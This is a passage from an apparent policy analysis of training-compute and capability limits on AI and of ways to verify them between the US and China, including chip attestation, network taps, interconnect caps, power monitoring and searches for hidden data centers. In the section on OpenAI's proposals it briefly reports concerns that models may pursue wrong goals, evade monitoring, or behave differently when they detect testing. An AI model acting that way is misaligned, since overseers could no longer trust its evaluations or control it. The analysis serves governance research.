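The second stage has become very important. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar results from pretraining but score 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Progress across the industry also sped up when companies turned to this method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before.

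A compute threshold can cover reinforcement learning if it adds later training to the total, as California's does. But no existing threshold counts inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasoned for longer or tried each problem many times.

Extra attempts can take little computing power for a single attacker. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each fragment of text it writes needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per fragment, so 100 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 fragments long, would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

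- Total compute: 100 × 10,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- Time on the equivalent of one H100 at 40% utilization: 2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 500 seconds, or about eight minutes.

Chips usually reach lower utilization during inference, so the job might take an hour. A cap on total chips would limit how many people could use this kind of added ability at once, but it would barely hinder a single criminal.

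Developers can also make a model more capable without any training by building software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work on a task for days. Ansari argues that, because of such techniques, the claim that training compute determines capability is "empirically false at the frontier", but would keep thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve closer attention. That seems right, since larger training runs still improve models, though they are no longer the only way to do so.

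Rules on inference could fill part of the gap. Ansari assessed 20 possible rules and found that companies already sell the basic technology needed for 15 of them. None was adequate against a technically strong government running the models itself, so the rules would be more useful for policing companies and their customers than for verifying a treaty.

### Distillation and open-weight models

A developer can also benefit from compute that someone else has already used, by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is called distillation. The compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count toward the new model's total, so a fairly small training run can produce a surprisingly capable model.

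On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competitors in their terms of service.

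Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, export controls on chips cannot preserve the American lead by themselves, and American companies would also have to detect and block customers who collect outputs in bulk. Distillation would do less to undermine a limit that covered both countries, because it mainly helps followers catch up, and if nobody could train past the limit, there would be no new, stronger models to copy. But followers could still distill today's best models.

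Many of the resulting models are open to everyone. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap looks larger in hacking. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months in October, close to the British institute's estimate.

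If that gap persisted, anyone could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. Nobody has released such an open-weight model yet, so a training limit might still prevent this if it were low enough and took effect soon enough. Once someone releases one, a limit could only stop developers from training more dangerous models.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

A limit on what models can do, instead of on how much compute went into them, would account for better training methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal to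 limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives a model some text one fragment at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's scores for its older models come from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. The percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual choice:

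- GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, as if it had given the right fragment a probability of 37% every time.
- GPT-4 scored about 0.91, equivalent to 40%.
- Newer models have scored below 0.8, equivalent to more than 45%.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, equivalent to roughly 50%, but does not know what they will be (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

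Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but he raised three objections to a limit on this measure. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives the details.

Perplexity measures only pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a better perplexity score than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan on this point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that they show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable.

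Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training in a way that worsens the score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any fragment containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the developer's training code and data.

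The third objection is that a limit could make models less safe. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

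Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people fear, but they are harder to quantify, and a model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested.

Anthropic does have an interest in the details. Davidmanheim notes that its models split each word into more fragments than OpenAI's, which makes them look closer to any limit on perplexity per fragment. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would be easy, and Kaplan's three objections would still apply afterwards.

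Larsen and his co-authors, all critics of racing to superintelligence, still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing if a competent third party judged compliance. Their larger worry is that better methods would accumulate unused during the pause, and a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. This resembles the "dry tinder" objection to Plan A. A ceiling on training compute has the same weakness.

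Another drawback of perplexity for a treaty is that inspectors cannot measure it from power use or chip counts. They would need access to the model itself and test text that the developer had not seen. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman do not say who would check, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The two kinds of limit might work best together, with compute determining which training runs inspectors examine and capability tests determining whether a developer may continue.

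### Which dangers a training limit would reduce

A limit on training would help most against loss of control, because the systems people fear most do not exist yet. It would help least against governments that let software make military decisions, because they can already do that with today's models.

| Danger | What a training limit could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | More capable general models | Existing models made more capable by agent software or longer reasoning |
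| Cyberattacks | Models better at hacking than today's | Attacks with models already released |
| Biological and chemical weapons | General models with more expertise | Downloaded models, and specialized biological tools that need little compute |
| Military decisions without humans | Very little | Targeting or launch advice from existing models |

To counter the misuse of existing models, governments would need other measures, such as fixing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking the customers of AI companies. A training limit could give them more time to put these measures in place before attackers had more capable models.

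### Evidence that could settle the question

Much of this disagreement is about facts that AI companies could measure. Davidson wants them to publish data on how much their new methods help at different scales. A company could train small, medium and large models with both its 2024 methods and its current ones, then compare the gains. If small models gained little, a ceiling on compute could remain effective for years. If they gained as much as large ones, the ceiling would have to keep falling. The curves OpenAI and Anthropic have published do not show this, because they plot perplexity against time rather than compute.

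A second experiment would apply the best current reinforcement learning and agent software to a pretrained model from several years ago. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone would be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If the old model kept improving with no sign of leveling off, that would support their view, and a limit would have to cover reinforcement learning and research as well as pretraining. If it soon stopped improving, the case for limiting large training runs would be much stronger.

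Evidence on misuse would have to come from real attacks. If investigators found that most AI-assisted attackers used models at least a year old, a limit on new training would do little to protect victims for some time. But if attackers mostly switched to each new model within weeks, even a short delay in developing the most advanced models would give defenders useful time.

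## Can each side check how the other uses its chips?

In small tests and simulations, simple instruments can distinguish chips training a model from chips answering customers. But a limit on compute would need a complete inspection system that worked in a large data center whose owner might be trying to cheat, and nobody has demonstrated one.

### Checking a rival without learning its secrets

Suppose the United States and China banned training runs above a certain size. In American data centers, the US government would have to show compliance, making it the "prover", and China would check, making it the "verifier". In Chinese data centers they would swap roles. The verifier needs to know whether a banned run took place. The prover wants to reveal only that, because the same chips may hold a company's unreleased model, its customers' conversations or military work. Knowing a chip's location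 doesn't help much, since a chip can take part in a banned run without moving.

If inspectors read the data center's own records, they would see those secrets, and the prover could falsify the records anyway. Monitoring equipment would also be hard to trust, because a Chinese official could not be sure that an American device was accurate, and an American official would suspect a Chinese device of spying. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, therefore assumes that neither government will trust any chip that its own country did not make and assemble, even after inspecting it. It also assumes the hardest possible opponent, a government that colludes with all its companies and has the best hackers in the world.

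The verifier does have one advantage, which is that a cheat wants to stay hidden. A criminal hacker who fails today can try again tomorrow, but a government that secretly breaks an agreement loses its secret the first time someone catches it. Cankaya therefore tries to make cheating a bad bet, not to make it impossible. It is a bad bet when the chance of detection, multiplied by the cost of getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If getting caught would cost a government five times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 20% should deter it. (This reasoning fails if getting caught costs nothing, so it depends on enforcement.)

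The two sides would also need a way to tell cheating from malfunction. A record could fail a check because of cheating, a software bug or a random memory error. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation, but a cheat could always blame a malfunction if the verifier accepted every excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of deeper investigations that ends in a clear finding of error or malice, though writing that procedure may be as hard as building the equipment.

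### Checks built into the chip

An on-chip mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware, the basic software that controls it. There are four main proposals.

Attestation lets a chip prove what software it is running. Nvidia's H100 already has a commercial version, which works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature and refuses to run anything else.
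3. The chip uses the key to sign a report on its firmware and settings.
4. Someone elsewhere checks the signature on the report.

A customer renting a chip can use this to confirm that nobody has replaced the firmware. A government would learn less, because approved firmware can also run banned training. The government would also have to trust the company that installed the key.

Confidential computing goes further by creating a protected area inside the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. In principle, the two governments could agree on a small program to run there alongside a developer's training run and count its operations. The program would then give the verifier one signed statement, for example that the run had stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, without revealing the model or its data.

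The main difficulty is scale. Ansari reports that confidential computing on the H100 did not cover work spread across several chips, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. That finding comes from an older design study, and Nvidia had suggested it would add multi-chip support in its next generation. Security is a more lasting problem. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of Intel's processors, and designers of such systems generally do not try to protect them against sophisticated physical attacks. That may be acceptable for a bank that rents a server, but under a treaty the country being checked would own the hardware and the building, and so would have the physical access needed for such attacks.

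Under offline licensing, a circuit counts down the chip's allowance of operations, and at zero the chip slows down or stops until its owner enters a new signed license. (In one design it drops to 1% of its normal speed.) The owner can enter the license without connecting the chip to a network. An allowance of 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 29 days at 40% utilization:

- 10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds.

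A thousand chips with that allowance could still together do 10²⁴ operations, enough to reach MIRI's proposed ceiling. So licenses can cap a country's total computing, but they do not show what that computing was used for.

The circuits themselves would be small. One design scatters 10,000 security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each across a chip, for a total of about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the blocks would need more space than the design allows, because protection against tampering would make each one larger.

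The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would put a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. Everything going in or out of the chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, record which data the chip used, and block work that broke the rules. It is "flexible" because governments could change the rules without replacing the hardware. If somebody opened the case, the device would erase its keys and might blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

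FlexHEG could also help to prove that no hidden training run took place. If its records account for all of a chip's computing, there is no time left for one. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all its data through a second processor would slow the AI chip.

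### What is ready now

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready but a stronger one is not.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' records, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Location checks in software, chip registers, attestation with existing commercial features |
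| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, confidential computing for treaty checks, FlexHEG, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval, chips with built-in networking limits |

Of the eight mechanisms that Ansari's summary lists as at least partly usable now, only physical inspection can verify a claim about how someone used their chips. Most of the others monitor computing in a general way or let a government refuse access. The verification tools that a treaty would need most are still the least developed.

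On-chip mechanisms would also take a long time to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that they would need 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years before enough chips had them. If the leading manufacturers started in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and early 2035. MIRI expects the danger sooner. Even then, the millions of chips already installed would lack the mechanisms.

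Physical protection also has limits against a government. Ansari points out that a well-equipped laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. The greater risk is that someone adds a hidden weakness in the design or at the factory, where it would affect every chip on the production line. This risk supports Cankaya's refusal to rely on chips that both sides are supposed to trust.

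### Network taps and repeated work

An off-chip mechanism avoids some of these problems because it sits outside the chip, where inspectors can add it to an existing data center. Cankaya's system relies mainly on network taps, which copy the data passing through the cables between machines. The copies never leave the building. The process has five steps:

1. A splitter in an optical cable sends part of the light to a simple recording device.
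2. The device calculates a hash of the data, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one digit. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The verifier receives the signed hash, and the prover keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the records at random. The prover brings the data for those records into a secure room with no outside connection, where a computer confirms that the data still match the hashes.
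4. The computer repeats the declared work. If the prover says that a certain model gave a certain answer to a certain question, the same model should give the same answer again, apart from tiny rounding differences.
5. Only a result that both sides agreed on beforehand leaves the room, such as "consistent" or "inconsistent".

The hashes commit the prover to its original records. If it later invented new records to make a training run look innocent, they would not match the hashes that the verifier already held.

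The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of repeating all the work. If it checks one record in every 1,000 and a secret training run leaves 5,000 false records, the sample will include five of them on average.

- Chance that the verifier misses all of them: 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.7%.
- Chance that it finds at least one: 99.3%.

If only 100 of the prover's records were false, the verifier would have less than a 10% chance of finding one. Sampling therefore works well against long training runs but poorly against brief misuse of an approved model, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect.

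Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, because each can build its own recorder, attach it to the same cable and compare hashes. The recorders can be very simple because the complicated analysis happens elsewhere. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests that the prover attach its own splitter to each tap's output so that the prover can see everything the verifier receives. A related design from April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would also remove signals that a spy might hide in the timing of messages. Both governments would contribute to any random number the equipment needs, so that neither could choose it. The design's developers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

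A working installation would require much more than the device. Cankaya assumes that guards and cameras would record who enters the data center and what they touch, and that sensors would check for suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would check samples of the equipment. The target cost of the whole system is below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. For 10,000 H100s at about $30,000 each, 1% would be $3 million. That may be enough for the taps but seems optimistic if it also has to pay for round-the-clock guards.

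Cankaya wants this much detail because an agreement might cover more than the size of training runs, such as by requiring governments to approve each model before anyone uses it or by banning approved models from certain jobs. To check compliance with such rules, a verifier has to identify individual pieces of work. Cankaya argues that rough totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training, would not be enough to prevent secret development. A government that wanted only to prevent very large training runs could consider a simpler method.

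### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

To train a large model, a developer usually puts copies of it on many groups of chips, called nodes. Each node processes different data, and the nodes then exchange the resulting updates so that all the copies stay the same. During inference, the copies do not need to communicate, because one customer's answer does not depend on another's. An inspector can use this difference to tell training from inference without reading any messages.

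*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the size of the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Each update contains one two-byte number per parameter.

- Size of one update: 671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.34 × 10¹² bytes.
- Data that a node sends and receives for each update: about 2.7 × 10¹² bytes.
- Traffic with an update every 10 seconds: about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

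For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 fragments of text a second, at two bytes per fragment.

- Traffic: 72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

Training needs about 10¹¹ bytes a second and inference about 10⁶, a difference of roughly 100,000 times. The exact figures depend on the equipment, but even an estimate that was off by a factor of 100 would leave plenty of room for a limit between the two.

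An interconnect limit uses this gap by capping the speed of the connection between nodes. At one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second, the node in this example would take about a month to exchange a single update, and a full training run needs many thousands. The node would need a slightly higher cap for its text traffic, but training would still be far too slow.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026 on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. They installed software that measured the traffic between the servers, then trained two small language models and ran inference with text, image and video models. One of the supervisors at MIRI, Aaron Scher, also worked on MIRI's draft agreement.

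| Work | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second on average |
| Training with a method designed for slow connections | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes per second |
| Text answers | About 0.01 megabytes per second |

A traffic threshold of one megabyte per second separated training from inference in every case. The result for the training method designed for slow connections matters most, because developers are improving such methods quickly. That method cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still at least 150 times the threshold. Capping traffic at one megabyte per second would have kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

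Generating images left less room under the limit. The servers made only one picture every two seconds, yet their traffic reached 70% of the limit. A node with dozens of newer chips could make pictures much faster and would need a higher limit, so inspectors would have to adjust the limit to each company's business. They would also have to allow an exception for loading a model onto the chips, which briefly exceeds the limit.

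The test used four chips from 2020 and small models, without the fast connections of a frontier data center. The software also ran on the prover's own machines, so a dishonest prover could have changed the figures. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and say that it needs secure hardware. A separate prototype from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, limits traffic with dedicated network processors and would be a better starting point.

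Reinforcement learning could be a larger problem. The model spends most of its time producing attempts at a task, so the work is mostly inference, with little conventional training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether an interconnect limit would prevent reinforcement learning. If not, the limit might stop a developer from building a new model from scratch but not from making an existing one much more capable. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress, so this is the most important experiment still to do on interconnect limits.

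Such limits are cheap and easy to explain. Engineers can install a basic version in a couple of weeks, and the traffic totals reveal little about a company's models or customers. The main drawback for the prover is that it could no longer use the same nodes for large training runs that the agreement allows, unless inspectors lifted the cap.

### Measuring power

Training also produces a regular pattern in power use. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together, then less while they exchange results, and in a large cluster this cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such pattern because requests arrive at different times. A verifier could look for the pattern by attaching its own meter to the power supply, without trusting anything inside the building.

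Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this approach in October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They simulated the power use of an entire data center in two cases. In one, the main job was inference, and in the other it was a training run that the operator had not declared. Both included smaller training jobs in the background. Training is harder to detect when its rhythm drifts, which can happen when an overheated chip or a busy network slows the whole run. A test that looked for a beat at one fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

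The three researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It detected training in 96% to 100% of five-minute recordings and raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings without a hidden run. The meter only has to take two readings a second.

If a test has a 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest data center would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues solve this by combining the evidence from many periods before accusing anyone. The combined test is set to raise a false alarm for about one honest facility in 1,000.

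All of this evidence comes from simulated power use. Measurements of real data centers are mostly secret, so the simulation relies on published descriptions of training, and the researchers had to design the inference part themselves. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the meter will raise more false alarms. The meter also identifies training only by its rhythm, so it could mistake some scientific computing with a similar rhythm for training.

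The method would suit a data center that had promised to do no large-scale training at all. But MIRI's draft would still allow developers to do small runs and approved medium-sized ones, which the meter would also detect. The rhythm does not show how large a run is, so an inspector would need more information to tell a legal run from an illegal one.

A second study, from November, measured a real chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running a small language model or training it.

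Most earlier experiments taught a computer to recognize training from examples, which works less well on kinds of training not among the examples. Kimpson's monitor learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. It judged the current in five-second periods and raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training. On the day set aside for the final test, it detected all 188 training sessions that counted, some only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

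Both studies tested whether operators could disguise their training. The monitor on the H200 still flagged at least 99.9% of the training periods. The simulated data center meter missed 13% of the best-disguised runs even after a full day, but that disguise required 93% more compute in a small training test.

The rate of false alarms on the H200 would be a serious problem in a large data center. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. It raised no alarms during the less than half an hour it spent answering requests, but that is too short a test to show that alarms would be rare. Inspectors would have to combine alarms from many chips, as the October study combined periods, and nobody has tested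 that with this kind of sensor.

The monitor also depends on good recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor sounded the alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, which would be an annoying but obvious fault. A different gap was more dangerous because the monitor missed all 188 training sessions and raised no false alarms, so it seemed to be working perfectly. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly run some real training to check that the alarm still sounds.

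An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something its owner had not declared, which could be training or something else, such as a weather simulation. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. A company with thousands of customers would have to declare every kind of work those customers do and let inspectors record it. That might be practical for a data center that runs a few chatbots, but much less so for a general cloud provider.

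### How close the whole system is

These methods fail in different ways, so a verifier could combine them. If two independent checks each missed 13% of cheating attempts, about 1.7% would get past both. The checks would probably not be fully independent, since a government that knew about both would plan for both. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends adding intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits to the technical tools.

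| Method | What it can show | Best evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip mechanisms | How much a chip computed, and possibly what | Commercial attestation on single chips | Years of development; both sides must trust the chip |
| Taps and repeated work | Whether declared work really took place | Designs and early prototypes | Needs constant physical security |
| Interconnect limits | That nodes cannot easily train together | Four chips | May not stop reinforcement learning |
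| Power meter for a data center | A rhythm typical of training | Simulation | Cannot tell a legal run from an illegal one |
| Current sensor on a chip | Work that differs from the declaration | One chip for 23.4 hours | False alarms in a large data center |

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The firm also keeps a status report on the whole field, the Verification SitRep. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms for repeating and comparing work, but little on turning them into a system that people could install. It grades four necessary parts as not on track:

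- keeping the computers that repeat the work secure;
- reporting the results to the verifier;
- making sure that technicians have installed the taps correctly;
- guarding and auditing the building.

Independent experts had not yet tried to defeat the repeated-work system. Lucid sells verification technology and has an interest in showing that the field needs more work, but its account fits the published experiments, none of which involved a full data center.

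Lucid Computing plans to fill part of the gap within 18 months. It will install its equipment on two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute that will keep using them for its normal work. The equipment is meant to check where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they are running. The institute will organize attacks on the system without showing Lucid its plans, and the results will be published even if the system fails. This is a better test than any so far because the attackers will not be the people who built the system. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

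An instrument accurate enough for one agreement could be useless for another with a lower ceiling. Lucid wants to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, an error of that size could hide the work of 1,000 chips. Those chips would be enough to break MIRI's ceiling within a month, but far too few to threaten the 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling that Miotti and Aguirre propose.

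None of these tools would help much with checking AI in weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* is fairly optimistic about data centers, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as the military. A drone's computer is small and secret, and a military is unlikely to let a rival attach a sensor to it.

For data centers, a larger demonstration could settle most of the technical dispute. It would need several thousand modern chips serving real customers for at least a few months. One team would secretly run banned training at times of its choice, and another would try to catch it, with American and Chinese engineers on both teams. The Institute for Progress has proposed a similar contest on small clusters, which would be a sensible first stage.

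The organizers should publish the size of the largest training run that escaped detection, the number of alarms that inspectors could not explain, and any information the inspectors should not have learned. If the best team could not hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, governments could check even MIRI's strict ceiling in the data centers they know about. If it could hide 10²⁴ but not 10²⁷, governments could enforce only the higher ceiling with those tools. If inspectors spent most of their time on false alarms, or obtained a company's model, neither government would have much reason to let them in.

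## Could hidden data centers be found?

An instrument that detects training is useful only in data centers that inspectors know about. Suppose a government declared 50 data centers and passed every inspection, but left one site with 10,000 H100s off the list. That site could exceed MIRI's ceiling in under three days. The clean results from the other 50 might even do harm by reassuring a rival that had good reason to worry.

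The largest data centers are easy to find, and outside researchers have mapped dozens of them from satellite images and public documents. Smaller ones are much harder to find, and the smallest site searchers can detect depends mostly on whether they have electricity records they can trust.

### Why detection fails first

In their July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of a chip-based agreement into three problems:

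- preventing escape, which means making sure that monitored sites keep to the rules;
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means getting every new chip into a monitored site;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten then asked what happens to monitored sites, new chips and hidden sites as better training methods reduce the compute needed for a violation. Monitored sites stay manageable because inspectors watch each chip and, in the worst case, can cut power to the whole building. New chips stay manageable for some years because so few factories make them. Both jobs become more expensive as more people gain the means to cheat, but the methods still work. Hidden sites become harder to find because smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings to search. Koopmanschap and Barten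 therefore expect the detection of hidden sites to fail first.

Drafters have paid less attention to finding hidden data centers than to the other checks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found far more measures for monitored sites than for hidden ones. They found no measure for detecting hidden sites in two of the eight, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre.

### What gives a data center away

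A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* names cooling equipment as a key reason large sites can be found. Koopmanschap and Barten examined this sign and others for data centers of three sizes, from largest to smallest.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
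|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100s looks unusual because it needs heavy cooling but fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has chillers like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

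The evidence from power use is similar. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed very large sites. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night, so an inspector would still have to visit to identify a data center. At one megawatt, cold-storage warehouses and large hotels have similar loads too.

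### The evidence from satellite images

The 10-megawatt floor is based on a single test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

Four misses are little evidence, and the sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often it mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters because a program can find more data centers just by flagging more buildings. They acknowledge that their floor depends on this one analysis. Searchers might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

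Epoch AI's map of AI data centers is a larger demonstration, though it covers only very big sites. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, then checks them against permits and company documents. In November 2025 the map covered about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By mid-September 2026 it covered an estimated 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By late November Epoch AI listed 96 sites.

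That is quick progress for a group working mostly from public sources. The other 56% is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first. But most owners of the sites it has found were not trying to hide them. The smallest sites on its list are also a little under 50 megawatts, so the map doesn't show whether anyone could find a 10-megawatt site.

### Counting chips by owner

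Another approach is to subtract the chips with known owners from the total that manufacturers have sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million, of which Epoch AI had attributed 15.7 million to particular companies, leaving 4.5 million. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total.

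Chinese customers together own about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million. Smaller known companies and unknown buyers own the other 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A site that big would draw about a gigawatt, as much as the highest-power data center on Epoch AI's map, so satellites would almost certainly find it.

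The count is much less useful for ruling out a smaller site, because nobody traced the chips one by one. Epoch AI starts with chipmakers' revenue and divides the chips among the big buyers, using analysts' estimates and what each company spends on equipment. Nvidia, for example, discloses roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group, and analysts estimate how much each of them buys. In most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would be 0.05% of the total, far too little to show up in the count.

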